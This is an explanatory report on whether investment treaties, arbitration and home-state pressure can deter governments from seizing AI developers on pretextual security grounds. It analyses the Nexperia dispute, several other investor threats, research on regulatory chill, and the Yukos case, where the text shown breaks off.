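# Investment treaties, arbitration and international notification as checks on the seizure of AI developers

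## How a foreign investor can contest a seizure

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise to protect the property and businesses that each other's nationals hold on their territory. The most common form is the bilateral investment treaty (BIT), which has two parties. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted 3,369 investment agreements signed by the end of 2025 (*International investment agreements database update*, 2026). Many of them allow investor-state arbitration, in which an investor sues the host state (the state where the investment is) before an international tribunal, without waiting for its own government, the home state, to take up the case. Investors have used this procedure most often in disputes over oil, mines and power stations. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026)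 found relatively few claims by technology companies.

As governments take a closer interest in the companies that build advanced AI systems, one might take over a developer and say that national security requires it. This may well be true, since a state can reasonably worry about a model that can find exploitable flaws in critical software. But the government might instead want to punish an owner who funds the opposition or control what a popular chatbot shows to voters, and cite security because judges and legislators hesitate to question it. A seizure is pretextual when the state's real reason differs from the one it gives. Domestic law is the usual protection, but it can fail when a government is determined enough. Pressure from abroad is a possible backstop, and its most developed form is a claim under an investment treaty.

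A state can intervene in an AI developer without taking full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sketches a likely American path that starts with mandatory reporting and testing, moves to government permission for some training runs and releases, and then to classified development and priority access for defence agencies. Formal nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. Short of nationalisation, a state can also compel access to a model, the kind of demand behind the 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the Pentagon. It can appoint managers. It can also take shares, as the US government has done at the chipmaker Intel. An investor's possible claims depend on which of these measures the state has taken and how much the investor has lost as a result.

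### Who can bring a claim

The investor needs an investment treaty in force between its home state and the host state. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* explains that the home state is often the place of incorporation. Many pairs of states have no such treaty. China and the United States are one example, which may be why the Chinese-owned video app TikTok fought its American ban in American courts.

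An investment treaty protects nationals of the other party, so a company cannot use one against its own state. If the US government seizes an American developer, the developer can rely only on American law. The ICSID Convention, the 1965 treaty that set up the main arbitration centre, makes a narrow exception where the host state has agreed to treat a local company as foreign because foreigners control it. Otherwise, only the developer's foreign shareholders may be able to sue, each for the loss of its own stake and each under a treaty that covers it.

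An investor without treaty protection can sometimes gain it by moving its holding into a company in a country that has a treaty with the host state. Tribunals regard such a restructuring as an abuse if the dispute was already reasonably foreseeable, and the tobacco company Philip Morris lost its claim against Australia on this ground. Commentators already discuss the nationalisation of AI developers, so a state could argue that any restructuring from now on comes too late. A tribunal would probably want a more specific threat than general discussion, but the state's argument will get stronger with each new government measure.

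The claimant must also have a covered investment in the host state's territory. Most definitions are broad. The 2008 United States–Rwanda treaty, for example, covers any asset that an investor owns or controls, directly or indirectly, and that has the characteristics of an investment, including whole enterprises, shares, bonds, licences and intellectual property. Tribunals under the ICSID Convention usually also apply the "Salini test", which requires a contribution of money or assets, a certain duration, some risk and a benefit to the host state's economy. Shares in an AI developer should qualify easily. Lightfoot and colleagues think that source code, software and data could also qualify, though no published award has settled whether data does.

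Showing that the investment is in the host state can be harder. In *Apotex v. United States* the tribunal held that a Canadian drug maker preparing products in Canada for the American market was an exporter and had no investment in the United States. A tribunal might reach the same conclusion about an AI company that only sells subscriptions across a border. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, considers it arguable that the company has an investment where it needs a local licence or has to install servers. A foreign shareholder in the seized developer does not have this problem, because the shares are in a local company.

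### From notice to award

The investor begins by sending the host state a notice of dispute. Many treaties then require a cooling-off period, usually some months, in which they try to negotiate. A notice costs little, and investors often use it as a bargaining move. According to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei threatened treaty claims against most of the states that restricted its equipment in their 5G networks, but only the case against Sweden is under way. In June 2025, Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to stop operating there. Hikvision threatened a treaty claim while also challenging the order in a Canadian court.

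If the talks fail, the investor files a request for arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body with 159 member states according to ICSID's *Message from Martina* (2026). The main alternative is a tribunal under the rules of UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law. The treaty determines what the tribunal may decide. Some treaties, such as China's with Britain, Japan and Saudi Arabia, provide for arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation. A tribunal with that mandate may have no power to ask whether the host state's stated reason was genuine.

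The two sides then choose the arbitrators, normally three, exchange written arguments and evidence, and in most cases argue at a hearing before the tribunal issues its award. ICSID (2026) reports an average of 47 months from registration to conclusion, with about a quarter of its cases running for more than five years. Allen & Overy's *Key Findings in 2021 Empirical Study* (2021) found a longer average, 5.5 years, for cases published between June 2017 and May 2020. The losing side can then ask a new committee to annul an ICSID award. By the end of 2025, committees had annulled only 26 of 523 awards in whole or in part, so for most losers the request does little more than delay the outcome. Tribunals can recommend interim measures while a case is running, but they cannot force a government to comply.

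Allen & Overy also has the fullest figures on cost, though they are five years old and costs have probably risen. Investors spent $6.4 million on average and states $4.7 million, and the tribunal cost about $1 million more. The medians were $3.8 million for investors and $2.6 million for states. These sums are negligible for a sovereign wealth fund with a billion-dollar holding, but a small shareholder could not justify them without an outside funder.

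### What the investor has to prove

Nearly every investment treaty forbids expropriation unless it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and is compensated. Most bilateral investment treaties set compensation at fair market value or close to it.

Whether a government's stated reason was a pretext matters to the condition that a seizure serve a public purpose, but an investor who wants money seldom has to prove a pretext. A government that takes a company without paying owes compensation whatever its motive, and an investor who has been paid the full market price has little left to sue for, even if the motive was entirely political. When Britain excluded the Chinese power group CGN from the Sizewell C nuclear project in 2022, it paid the company £100 million, which Wolters Kluwer suggests may have averted a finding of unlawful expropriation. A rich state may therefore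 see the rule on expropriation as a requirement to pay more than a ban on seizure.

Expropriation can be direct or indirect. In a direct expropriation, the state takes title or physical possession. Russia did this to the investor Franz Sedelmayer when a presidential decree transferred to a government procurement department a building that his joint venture had a long-term right to use. A forced transfer of an AI developer's shares would be just as clearly direct, and White & Case give the outright seizure of a foreign company's servers as another example. In an indirect expropriation, the owner keeps the title but loses the benefit of ownership. Tribunals commonly ask whether the measures caused a "substantial deprivation" of the investment, meaning the loss of most of its value or of any meaningful ability to use and control it. The tribunal in *Manolium v. Belarus* found an indirect expropriation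 where unlawful taxes and enforcement measures ended with the state holding the investor's half-built construction project.

Under this test, government managers who take over an AI developer would probably deprive a controlling owner of its investment even if no shares changed hands. A foreign fund with a 3 per cent stake has no control to lose, so it would have to show that its shares had become nearly worthless, which could be difficult if the company keeps trading. Compelled access to a model would be a still weaker basis for a claim, because the developer keeps the model and can go on selling it. Eftekhar accepts that forced disclosure of algorithms might amount to indirect expropriation, but only if it destroys most of the investment's economic value. Some recent trade agreements restrict forced transfers of technology as such, and a claimant who can invoke one would do better to rely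 on it.

Fair and equitable treatment is usually the easier claim. This standard protects investors against arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, bad faith, opaque procedure, and breaches of specific assurances they relied on. The investor need not have lost nearly everything. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) found that claimants alleged a breach in about 85 per cent of cases with available information. Tribunals found one in about 70 per cent of the cases investors won, compared with about 25 per cent for indirect expropriation.

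Motive matters much more under this standard. A government that gives one reason and acts on another has behaved in bad faith, and it will often have hidden documents or skipped procedures to do so. A foreign shareholder could bring such a claim over compelled access or a temporary change of management as well as over a full takeover. The treaty's wording still matters. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, for instance, ties the standard to the minimum treatment that customary international law requires, which is harder to breach. Claims of discrimination against foreigners look less promising where a state seizes one of its own companies, because the domestic shareholders lose along with the foreign ones.

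### The state's defences

Under customary law, a state does not owe an investor compensation for losses caused by regulation in the public interest, including for security, if it acts in good faith, without discrimination and with due process. Lightfoot and colleagues add that a state may not use these grounds as a pretext, but they observe that tribunals tend to review the fairness of the process more than the merits of the result. A government that prepares and documents its case carefully therefore has an advantage over one that acts in a hurry, whatever their motives.

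A state that has breached a treaty can plead necessity, a defence in customary international law. It must show that it faced a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, that the breach was the only way to protect that interest, and that the breach did not seriously impair another essential interest. States have seldom met this test, although one tribunal accepted the plea over an economic emergency. The "only way" requirement would be the main obstacle in a case about AI. A government worried about a dangerous model can usually restrict its release, require tighter security or send in inspectors, and it would have to show why these measures were not enough. The plea would be strongest where a developer had lost control of something dangerous and refused to cooperate. Some treaties also contain a security exception, which frees the state from its obligations for measures protecting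 its essential security interests and is potentially a much stronger defence.

### What an award is worth

An investor who wins will normally receive money and will almost certainly not get the company back. A tribunal may in principle order a state to return the property, but treaties based on the US model let the state pay damages instead, and the ICSID Convention requires its members to enforce only the financial part of an award. After four or five years of proceedings, there might also be little left to return, since an AI developer's value lies largely in its staff and in models that quickly become outdated.

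Money is also an imperfect substitute for a company that is growing fast. Treaties commonly set compensation for a lawful expropriation at the market value just before the taking, so the state keeps any later growth. Some tribunals have awarded more when the taking was unlawful. In *ADC v. Hungary*, a dispute over terminals at Budapest airport, the tribunal used the value at the date of the award because it had risen since the taking. Proof that the stated purpose was a pretext could change the amount, since a taking without a public purpose is unlawful even if the state offers to pay.

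Most claimants get much less than they ask for. UNCTAD reports a median claim of $162.4 million for 2015 to 2024 and a median award of $40 million; a few very large cases raised the average award to $233.9 million. HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that ICSID tribunals upheld claims in part or in full in 37 per cent of the cases they decided in the year to June 2026, down from 57 per cent a year earlier, and that 70 per cent of decided cases ended without damages. A single year contains few cases, however, and the average share without damages over ICSID's whole history is 55 per cent.

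An investor that wins an award must still collect it. ICSID members must treat the sum in an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own courts. Awards from other tribunals depend on the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts recognise foreign arbitral awards unless one of a short list of objections applies. Either way, the investor has to find assets it can reach, and state immunity generally protects embassies, military property and other things in public use. Arent Fox's *New ICSID Report Shows High Level of Satisfaction of ICSID Awards* (2024) reports that 100 of 151 damages awards were complied with voluntarily or settled afterwards. The remaining third matters more here, because a government that seizes companies on false grounds may be less likely to pay than most.

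### How a claim might deter

The most obvious way a treaty claim can check a seizure is by making it more expensive. Investors won money in 29 per cent of concluded treaty cases, according to UNCTAD's *Investment policy trends* (2026), and successful claimants received on average about a quarter of what they asked for. A claim is therefore worth roughly seven cents per dollar claimed, payable years later. This estimate is too low for an outright seizure, because it leaves out the 17 per cent of cases that settled and averages in many weak complaints about regulation. An outright taking without compensation is about as strong a claim as an investor can have. Even so, the state owes treaty compensation only for the foreign-owned part of the company that a treaty covers. If that part is a tenth of the shares, the state could pay for it in full and still take the other nine tenths at whatever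 price its own courts allow.

A claim can also expose the state's stated reason for the seizure to scrutiny. The state has to defend its decision before arbitrators it does not control, who can ask for documents and question witnesses. A government that knows this in advance may be more careful about what it does, or perhaps only about what it puts in writing. The effect depends on publicity, which is limited. Tribunals issued at least 78 substantive decisions in 2024, of which UNCTAD found 39 in the public domain, and the terms of most settlements stay confidential. Tribunals also tend to decide no more than they need to. If the state paid nothing, the arbitrators can award compensation without ruling on why it acted, so the investor's easiest route to compensation may leave open whether the stated reason was a pretext.

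Finally, a seizure that harms foreign investors gives their home government cause to act. It can protest, threaten trade measures, rally allies or bring a claim in its own name, and a large trading partner has far more leverage than any tribunal. But once the investor and the host state have consented to ICSID arbitration, the ICSID Convention bars the home state from pursuing the same dispute by formal diplomatic claim unless the host state fails to comply with the award. Informal contacts to encourage a settlement are still allowed. The home government also has to learn of the measure in time. Duties to notify allies or international bodies of emergency measures could help, since a notice can arrive within days, years before an award.

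## Nexperia: the Dutch emergency order of 2025 and the claim that followed

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked an emergency law against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that mass-produces cheap, simple chips for cars, phones and solar panels. By mid-October, China had restricted the company's exports and the owner had given notice of a treaty claim. Although Nexperia does not develop AI, the case has much in common with a contested intervention in an AI developer, because a wealthy democracy used emergency powers over a technology company and the foreign owner called the security rationale political. The Netherlands also faced a treaty claim and pressure from a powerful home state at the same time, which allows a comparison of the two.

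### The order and the court's measures

Nexperia began as part of the Dutch electronics group Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and Wingtech, an electronics company listed in Shanghai, acquired a majority stake in December 2019. Other governments grew wary. Britain forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Newport, and Germany excluded it from some subsidies. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by American export controls. Nexperia had approached the Dutch economics ministry at the end of 2023 to discuss how to allay such concerns, and the talks were still going on in 2025.

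Economics minister Vincent Karremans sent parliament a timeline, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (Karremans, 2025). According to the timeline, his ministry received the first specific warnings on 18 September. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was allegedly moving money, technology and intellectual property to an outside company that he controlled and largely owned. The ministry also heard of advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough had moved. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and he issued his order five days later.

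The Dutch minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had invoked before. The act is meant to secure supplies in wartime or in "related or associated extraordinary circumstances". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the order as a one-year ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff. In practice, the company had to ask before making such changes. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future as a European business or Europe's supply of its chips. Ordinary production could continue.

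The order did not transfer shares or replace managers. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, Karremans compared the state's role to that of a supervisor and called reports of a takeover incorrect. That describes the order fairly when taken alone, but a year-long veto over a company's main decisions still seriously limits its owner.

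Wingtech lost control through a separate court case. On 1 October some of Nexperia's own directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, a specialised company court, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The court provisionally suspended him the next day. After a hearing on 6 and 7 October it extended the suspension for the length of the proceedings, appointed a non-executive director with a decisive vote, and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares with an administrator. The judges saw reason to suspect conflicts of interest, self-enrichment, risks to the group's finances and improper attempts to dismiss staff and fellow directors.

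The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the two procedures completely separate. They had the same trigger, as Karremans later acknowledged, and the state joined the court case as an interested party to explain its order. But the directors started the case and the judges made their own findings. Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026) reported that in February 2026, after a further hearing, the court ordered a formal investigation and kept the emergency measures in place.

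### China's export restrictions and the suspension

On 4 October, before the order was public, China told the Netherlands that products from Nexperia's Chinese sites would need an export licence. Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut, package and test the chips. Without the Chinese plants, much of the European output could not reach customers. Shortages followed, and some manufacturers had to stop production.

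The order became public on 12 October, when others disclosed it. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) said it had not announced the order earlier because the matter was commercially sensitive. Three days later, Wingtech served its treaty notice on the Dutch foreign and economics ministries.

The export problem eased through talks involving several governments, including the Dutch. On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports of Nexperia's chips. The United States also suspended, for a year from 10 November, a new rule that would have extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, while a Dutch delegation was in Beijing, but did not revoke it. Nexperia still had to tell him when it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites,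 and the court's measures stayed in force.

### Arbitration and the rival lawsuits

Arbitration had probably not begun by late 2026. Sterling (2026), in *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure*, reported that the October notice opened a six-month settlement period and that any case would go to ICSID. The six months ended in April 2026. In May Wingtech publicly demanded compensation of €6.8 billion, or roughly $8 billion, according to DutchNews' *Wingtech demands €6.8b compensation for Nexperia intervention* (2026). Techzine still described the company as preparing its case. Press accounts from November list lawsuits in Dutch and Chinese courts but no pending arbitration, though Wingtech could file a request at any time.

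Wingtech has been quicker to use Chinese courts. In May 2026 it filed suit in Dongguan, in southern China, against three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives. It sued under the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies claim damages from anyone who helps carry out a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures". According to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and an order that the defendants get the Dutch minister's order revoked and the Amsterdam proceedings ended. If they cannot, it wants them to hand over Nexperia's main operating companies without payment.

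A Dutch company has no power to revoke a minister's order, so the second demand amounts to a claim for the business itself. Orrick thinks Wingtech is probably also trying to force Nexperia to negotiate. The first suit under this law, in October 2024, was settled within 39 days, after the court seized the defendant's ship. In August the Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. The freeze came three months after the lawsuit, whereas an ICSID case takes about four years on average.

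Nexperia has responded with legal action in the Netherlands. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that the company accuses Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese arm of running the Chinese business outside the group's control since October 2025. When the news broke, Wingtech said it had not yet received a summons. On 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese arm from relying in the EU on a Chinese judgment that would limit Nexperia's patent and trademark rights.

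The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims filed in China in May and not to enforce a recent Chinese preservation order, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China. Each country's courts can therefore put pressure on assets within their reach but cannot easily enforce their rulings in the other country.

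### How strong the treaty claim is

The treaty between China and the Netherlands has no security exception, which in that respect favours investors. Gáspár-Szilágyi, in *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*, a 2024 study of China's treaties with EU states, concludes that states face a higher risk of Chinese claims where the treaty has a modern arbitration clause and no such exception. The Netherlands might object that Wingtech holds its Nexperia shares through a Hong Kong company. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a detailed legal analysis of the case, nevertheless considers that Wingtech qualifies as an investor and its stake as a covered investment.

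The weakest of the main claims is that the order itself was an indirect expropriation. Wingtech would have to show that the order substantially deprived it of its investment. Tribunals have found expropriation where a state displaced managers or took over running a company, and continued production would not by itself defeat the claim. But the order only gave the minister a power to intervene. Wolters Kluwer notes that he had not yet used it to block any decision, so any loss of control through the order remained hypothetical. The order's suspension after seven weeks weakens the claim further.

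The court's measures look much more like a deprivation. Wingtech lost its chief executive and its votes, and its auditor refused to approve the 2025 accounts because it could not get information from Nexperia's subsidiaries outside China. But Wingtech remains the owner, the measures are provisional, and they came from a regular procedure started by Nexperia's own directors. A state is responsible under international law for the acts of its courts as well as those of its ministers, but tribunals are reluctant to overrule a domestic court unless the proceedings were seriously unfair, and Wingtech took part in a full hearing. Wingtech would need evidence that the government had steered the case. The state's appearance as an interested party is not enough, because the works council also appeared as one.

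Fair and equitable treatment is the better claim. Wingtech can argue that the government stretched a law meant for war and comparable emergencies. The ministry said that it wanted to prevent shortages "in an emergency", which suggests that no emergency had begun. LexBlog's *Legal Analysis of the Nexperia Case in the Netherlands* (2026) adds that the Dutch government had approved Wingtech's acquisition and so created expectations that it later betrayed. That argument seems weaker, since approving an acquisition does not commit the government to leaving the company alone whatever the new owner does.

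The Dutch reply is that the 1952 act was already in force when Wingtech invested, and that a reasonable investor knows that ordinary goods can become critical in a crisis. Even a misuse of the act would not necessarily breach the treaty. The Wolters Kluwer analysis cites *Gavrilović v. Croatia*, where the tribunal required something like blatant disregard of the law, malicious misapplication or a lack of good faith, and expresses doubt that the Dutch conduct was that bad.

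Much would then depend on whether the stated reason was the real one. The Enterprise Chamber's decision contains evidence that is awkward for the Dutch government. Orrick reports that it cites a record of a June 2025 conversation in which American officials indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to escape the new ownership rule. The United States published that rule one day before the Dutch order, according to Karremans, or on the same day, according to Orrick. The Dutch government told the court that it had been preparing the order before the American rule came in.

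Karremans denied any American influence. In written answers to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2025), he said that the earlier talks had mainly concerned Dutch worries about the rule and took place well before his ministry had a fuller picture of Zhang's conduct. The judges' doubts about Zhang support his account. The two motives also overlap, because if American restrictions threatened Nexperia's business, removing Zhang would have served the security of supply that the minister cited. A tribunal might criticise the government for giving an incomplete account, but this evidence does not establish a pretext. A Dutch court also made the June conversation public before any arbitrator could ask for it.

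Wingtech could also invoke the treaty's right to transfer capital freely, arguing that every transfer out of the Netherlands now carried a risk of ministerial intervention. Wolters Kluwer thinks it unlikely that the minister would have blocked purely financial transfers, because his concern was with machinery and know-how. The treaty defines investment broadly, so a tribunal could decide that the transfer right covers machinery and know-how too, as one did with detained ships in *Karkey v. Pakistan*. But Wingtech would presumably have to identify a transfer that the order stopped. It would also have to explain why shipments to a company that Zhang personally controlled counted as Wingtech repatriating its investment.

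If Wingtech proved a breach, the Netherlands could still plead the necessity defence. Protecting chip production may well be an essential interest, and Karremans maintained that without his order the European part of production would soon have disappeared. It would be harder to show that there was no other way to protect it, because within two days of the order a court had suspended the man whose conduct was the problem. The government can answer that it could not count on the directors to go to court or on the judges to act so quickly. That is a reasonable defence of the decision on 30 September, but a poor one of keeping the order in force after 7 October. According to the transcript of a December 2025 debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, a member of parliament asked the minister much the same question.

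The amount claimed looks far too high. Nexperia made a profit of $331 million in 2024, so $8 billion is about 24 times its annual earnings and well above the roughly $4.5 billion that Wingtech paid for it. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* describes the sum as the supposed value of the whole company, which Wingtech still owns. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, considers a full award unlikely, partly because the Netherlands can attribute the losses to the court's measures. A realistic claim over the order alone would cover seven weeks of restrictions. It might also cover the damage from China's response, if a tribunal were willing to hold the Netherlands liable for retaliation by the investor's own government.

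### Why the Netherlands backed down

The treaty did not prevent the order. Karremans told parliament that he had weighed the legal and economic risks in advance and judged that doing nothing was riskier. He did not say whether the legal risks included a treaty claim, but the ministry almost certainly knew that the owner was Chinese.

The notice does not seem to have caused the suspension either. The export restrictions came 11 days before the notice, and factories were stopping months before the six-month settlement period was due to end. In his letter of 19 November, Karremans wrote that the Chinese authorities now appeared to be granting export permits and that a suspension would help the talks with Beijing. He added that Nexperia showed no sign of repeating the conduct that had worried him and that the court's measures reassured him. He did not mention Wingtech's notice, though this proves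 little, since a government has good reason not to reveal that it fears a lawsuit. But the timing of the suspension matches changes in the chip supply much more closely than any step in the treaty procedure.

China's measure was not the only reason the minister suspended the order. The United States had suspended its ownership rule, which removed one source of pressure on Nexperia, and the court's measures had made the order largely redundant, so the minister gave up little by suspending it. A year later Wingtech still had not regained control of Nexperia, which was what it most wanted, because the Dutch government could suspend its own order but could not instruct the judges. In July 2026 the two governments agreed only to create favourable conditions for the companies to negotiate, according to MLex's *China, Netherlands support talks to resolve Nexperia-Wingtech dispute* (2026).

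China's retaliation was fast, but it also hit carmakers that had no part in the dispute and widened the split between Nexperia's European and Chinese halves. It worked because Nexperia's production depended on plants in China. A home state could not have done the same without a similar hold over the company or over something else the host state needs. The pressure also did not depend on whether the minister was right, and China would presumably have reacted the same way to an order that every arbitrator considered justified.

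Karremans told parliament that the act was highly unlikely to be used again because the facts of the case were unusual. In December he conceded that he "could certainly have handled things differently". He may have regretted the diplomacy more than the order, which he had defended in a newspaper interview weeks earlier.

### Threats and payments elsewhere

In three other disputes the investor threatened a claim or received a payment that may have avoided one. In one, Colombia's competition authority ordered Uber to stop its ride-hailing service in December 2019, after a complaint from a business linked to the taxi trade. Uber warned the government that the order breached the trade agreement between Colombia and the United States. It left the country on 1 February 2020 and returned before the end of the month with a new model, in which customers formally rented a car with a driver. In June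 an appeal court in Bogotá overturned the ban because the complaint had come too late. The court's ruling and the change in Uber's contracts explain the result well enough, though the threat may have made officials more tolerant of the new model.

After Coupang, an American-incorporated company that runs South Korea's largest online shop, disclosed a leak of data from some 34 million customer accounts in November 2025, several Korean authorities opened inquiries. In January 2026 two American shareholders, Greenoaks and Altimeter, gave notice of a claim under the trade agreement between the two countries. They accused the Korean government of using the leak as a pretext to attack the company for the benefit of its competitors. They also asked the US trade representative to investigate and to consider trade measures. The inquiries continued, and in February a government-led team published findings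 that blamed poor security management at Coupang. The notice therefore did not stop an inquiry into a real leak, though it may have affected the size of later penalties. The request for trade measures probably worried the Korean government more than the notice did, because the country depends on the American market.

Britain paid the Chinese power group CGN to leave the Sizewell C nuclear project before CGN had brought any claim. CGN held a fifth of the company developing the plant, and the British government bought it out for £100 million in November 2022 as part of a larger investment in the project. The government may have paid to avoid arbitration, but that was perhaps not the main reason, since the limited arbitration clause in China's treaty with Britain would have made it difficult for CGN to contest the exclusion itself. Britain also had a commercial reason to part on good terms,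 because CGN was a large investor in another British nuclear plant, Hinkley Point C.

### Evidence from studies of regulatory chill

Scholars study the influence of threatened claims on governments under the name "regulatory chill". They usually use the term to criticize how governments give up legitimate rules on health or the environment because they fear expensive arbitration. Anyone who hopes that treaties will deter pretextual seizures is relying on the same fear. The threat of a claim also affects governments with good motives, and it may deter a cautious ministry with an honest case more than a leader who wants to punish an opponent.

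Studies of how investment treaties affect regulators have produced conflicting results. *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals* (Van Harten and Scott, 2016) drew on interviews, mainly with current and former officials in Ontario, and found that ministries had changed how they vetted proposals to take account of trade law, including the risk of investor claims. Christine Côté's doctoral thesis *A Chilling Effect?* (2014) surveyed Canadian regulators in health, safety and the environment and found little sign that investment treaties affected their decisions, partly because many of them knew little about the treaties. Both findings could be right, because lawyers at the centre of government may screen out risky proposals without telling the specialists who drafted them why.

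Statistical work indicates that treaty claims deter regulation in some circumstances. Carolina Moehlecke's *The Chilling Effect of International Investment Disputes* (2020) found that Philip Morris's claims slowed the spread across countries of the kinds of anti-smoking rule that the company was challenging. *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (Tarald Berge and Axel Berger, 2021) found a dampening effect mainly in states with capable bureaucracies, which are better able to notice a legal risk and act on it. This would suggest that the United States and European governments are among the easier ones to deter. But both studies concern general rules that officials prepare over years, whereas a few ministers may decide on a seizure in days.

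The clearest individual example is New Zealand, where the government said in 2013 that it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's plain cigarette packaging before bringing its own law into force. It passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost its treaty case. Most reversals are harder to interpret. Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999 and exempted 13 companies in 2004 after some had threatened arbitration, but the companies had also lobbied hard, and the government wanted the revenue. A state that retreats after such a threat usually also faces objections from business, voters or allies, as the Netherlands did.

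The evidence is also selective. The known cases may understate the effect of treaty claims, because researchers can't count the plans that governments drop after a private warning from their lawyers. On the other hand, investors and their lawyers like to take credit for reversals that would have happened anyway. The known cases better support the view that a treaty claim can delay a rule, or make it more expensive to exclude an investor, than the view that a claim can stop a government that believes, or says it believes, that its security is at stake.

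## Yukos and Koza İpek: two seizures that claimants called political

No tribunal has yet examined the Dutch minister's motives in the Nexperia case, and Wingtech still owns the company. Russia and Turkey went much further against two companies whose owners had fallen out with the government. Between 2003 and 2007 Russia dismantled the oil company Yukos, saying it was collecting unpaid taxes. In 2015 Turkey put trustees in charge of Koza İpek, a group with gold mines, newspapers and television channels, saying the group had links to terrorism. The owners of both companies called the stated reason a pretext. The main shareholders of Yukos won about $50 billion, but Koza İpek's British holding company lost its case without the arbitrators considering why Turkey acted.

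### How Yukos passed into state hands

In 2002 Yukos was Russia's largest oil company and one of the ten largest in the world by market value, according to IISD (2014), a research institute that follows investment disputes. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, financed opposition parties and publicly criticised President Vladimir Putin. He was also talking to American oil companies about selling them a large stake, so the government had both commercial and political reasons to want him removed. Police arrested him in October 2003.

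Yukos sold its oil through trading companies in low-tax Russian regions, as some of its competitors did. In April 2004 the tax ministry decided that these companies were shams and that their income belonged to Yukos. It demanded about $3.5 billion for the year 2000, and within a day a court barred Yukos from selling assets to raise the money. Similar demands for later years brought the total above $24 billion.

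In December 2004 the state auctioned about 77 per cent of Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that pumped most of Yukos's oil. Baikal Finance Group, a previously unknown company formed about two weeks earlier, won with a bid of $9.4 billion. The justice ministry's own adviser, the bank Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein, had valued the whole subsidiary at roughly $15 billion to $21 billion, depending on how it treated the tax debts. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikal. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006, Rosneft acquired most of what remained, and Yukos ceased to exist in November 2007. Russia never issued a nationalisation decree. Tax inspectors, bailiffs and judges carried out the seizure, and each could cite some legal authority for their actions.

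### Why the tribunals rejected the tax explanation

Three shareholders, Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum from Cyprus and Yukos Universal from the Isle of Man, started arbitration in 2005. According to an account from the claimants' side on Mondaq, Veteran was a pension fund for former Yukos employees, and the three together held more than 70 per cent of the company. They relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. Russia had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Tribunals with the same members heard the three cases together and issued their awards on 18 July 2014, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos* (2014).

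The shareholders had no written order showing that the government meant to destroy Yukos, so the arbitrators inferred its purpose from the conduct of officials. In effect, they asked whether a government that only wanted its taxes would have behaved this way.

The demands for value-added tax (VAT) were especially hard to explain. Russia does not charge VAT on exported oil, so the trading companies had owed none. The ministry held Yukos liable as the real exporter but refused it the exemption because the paperwork named the trading companies. When Yukos filed new returns in its own name, officials rejected them, saying it should have filed by month instead of by year. VAT and the related penalties made up more than half of the total demand.

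Officials also made it difficult for Yukos to pay. The government ignored or refused the company's repeated settlement proposals. Bailiffs targeted the main production subsidiary first, although a tax collector would normally start by selling assets the business could do without. Prosecutors pursued employees and put pressure on the auditor, PwC, which eventually withdrew its approval of ten years of Yukos accounts. Russia called expert witnesses but none of the officials who had made the decisions.

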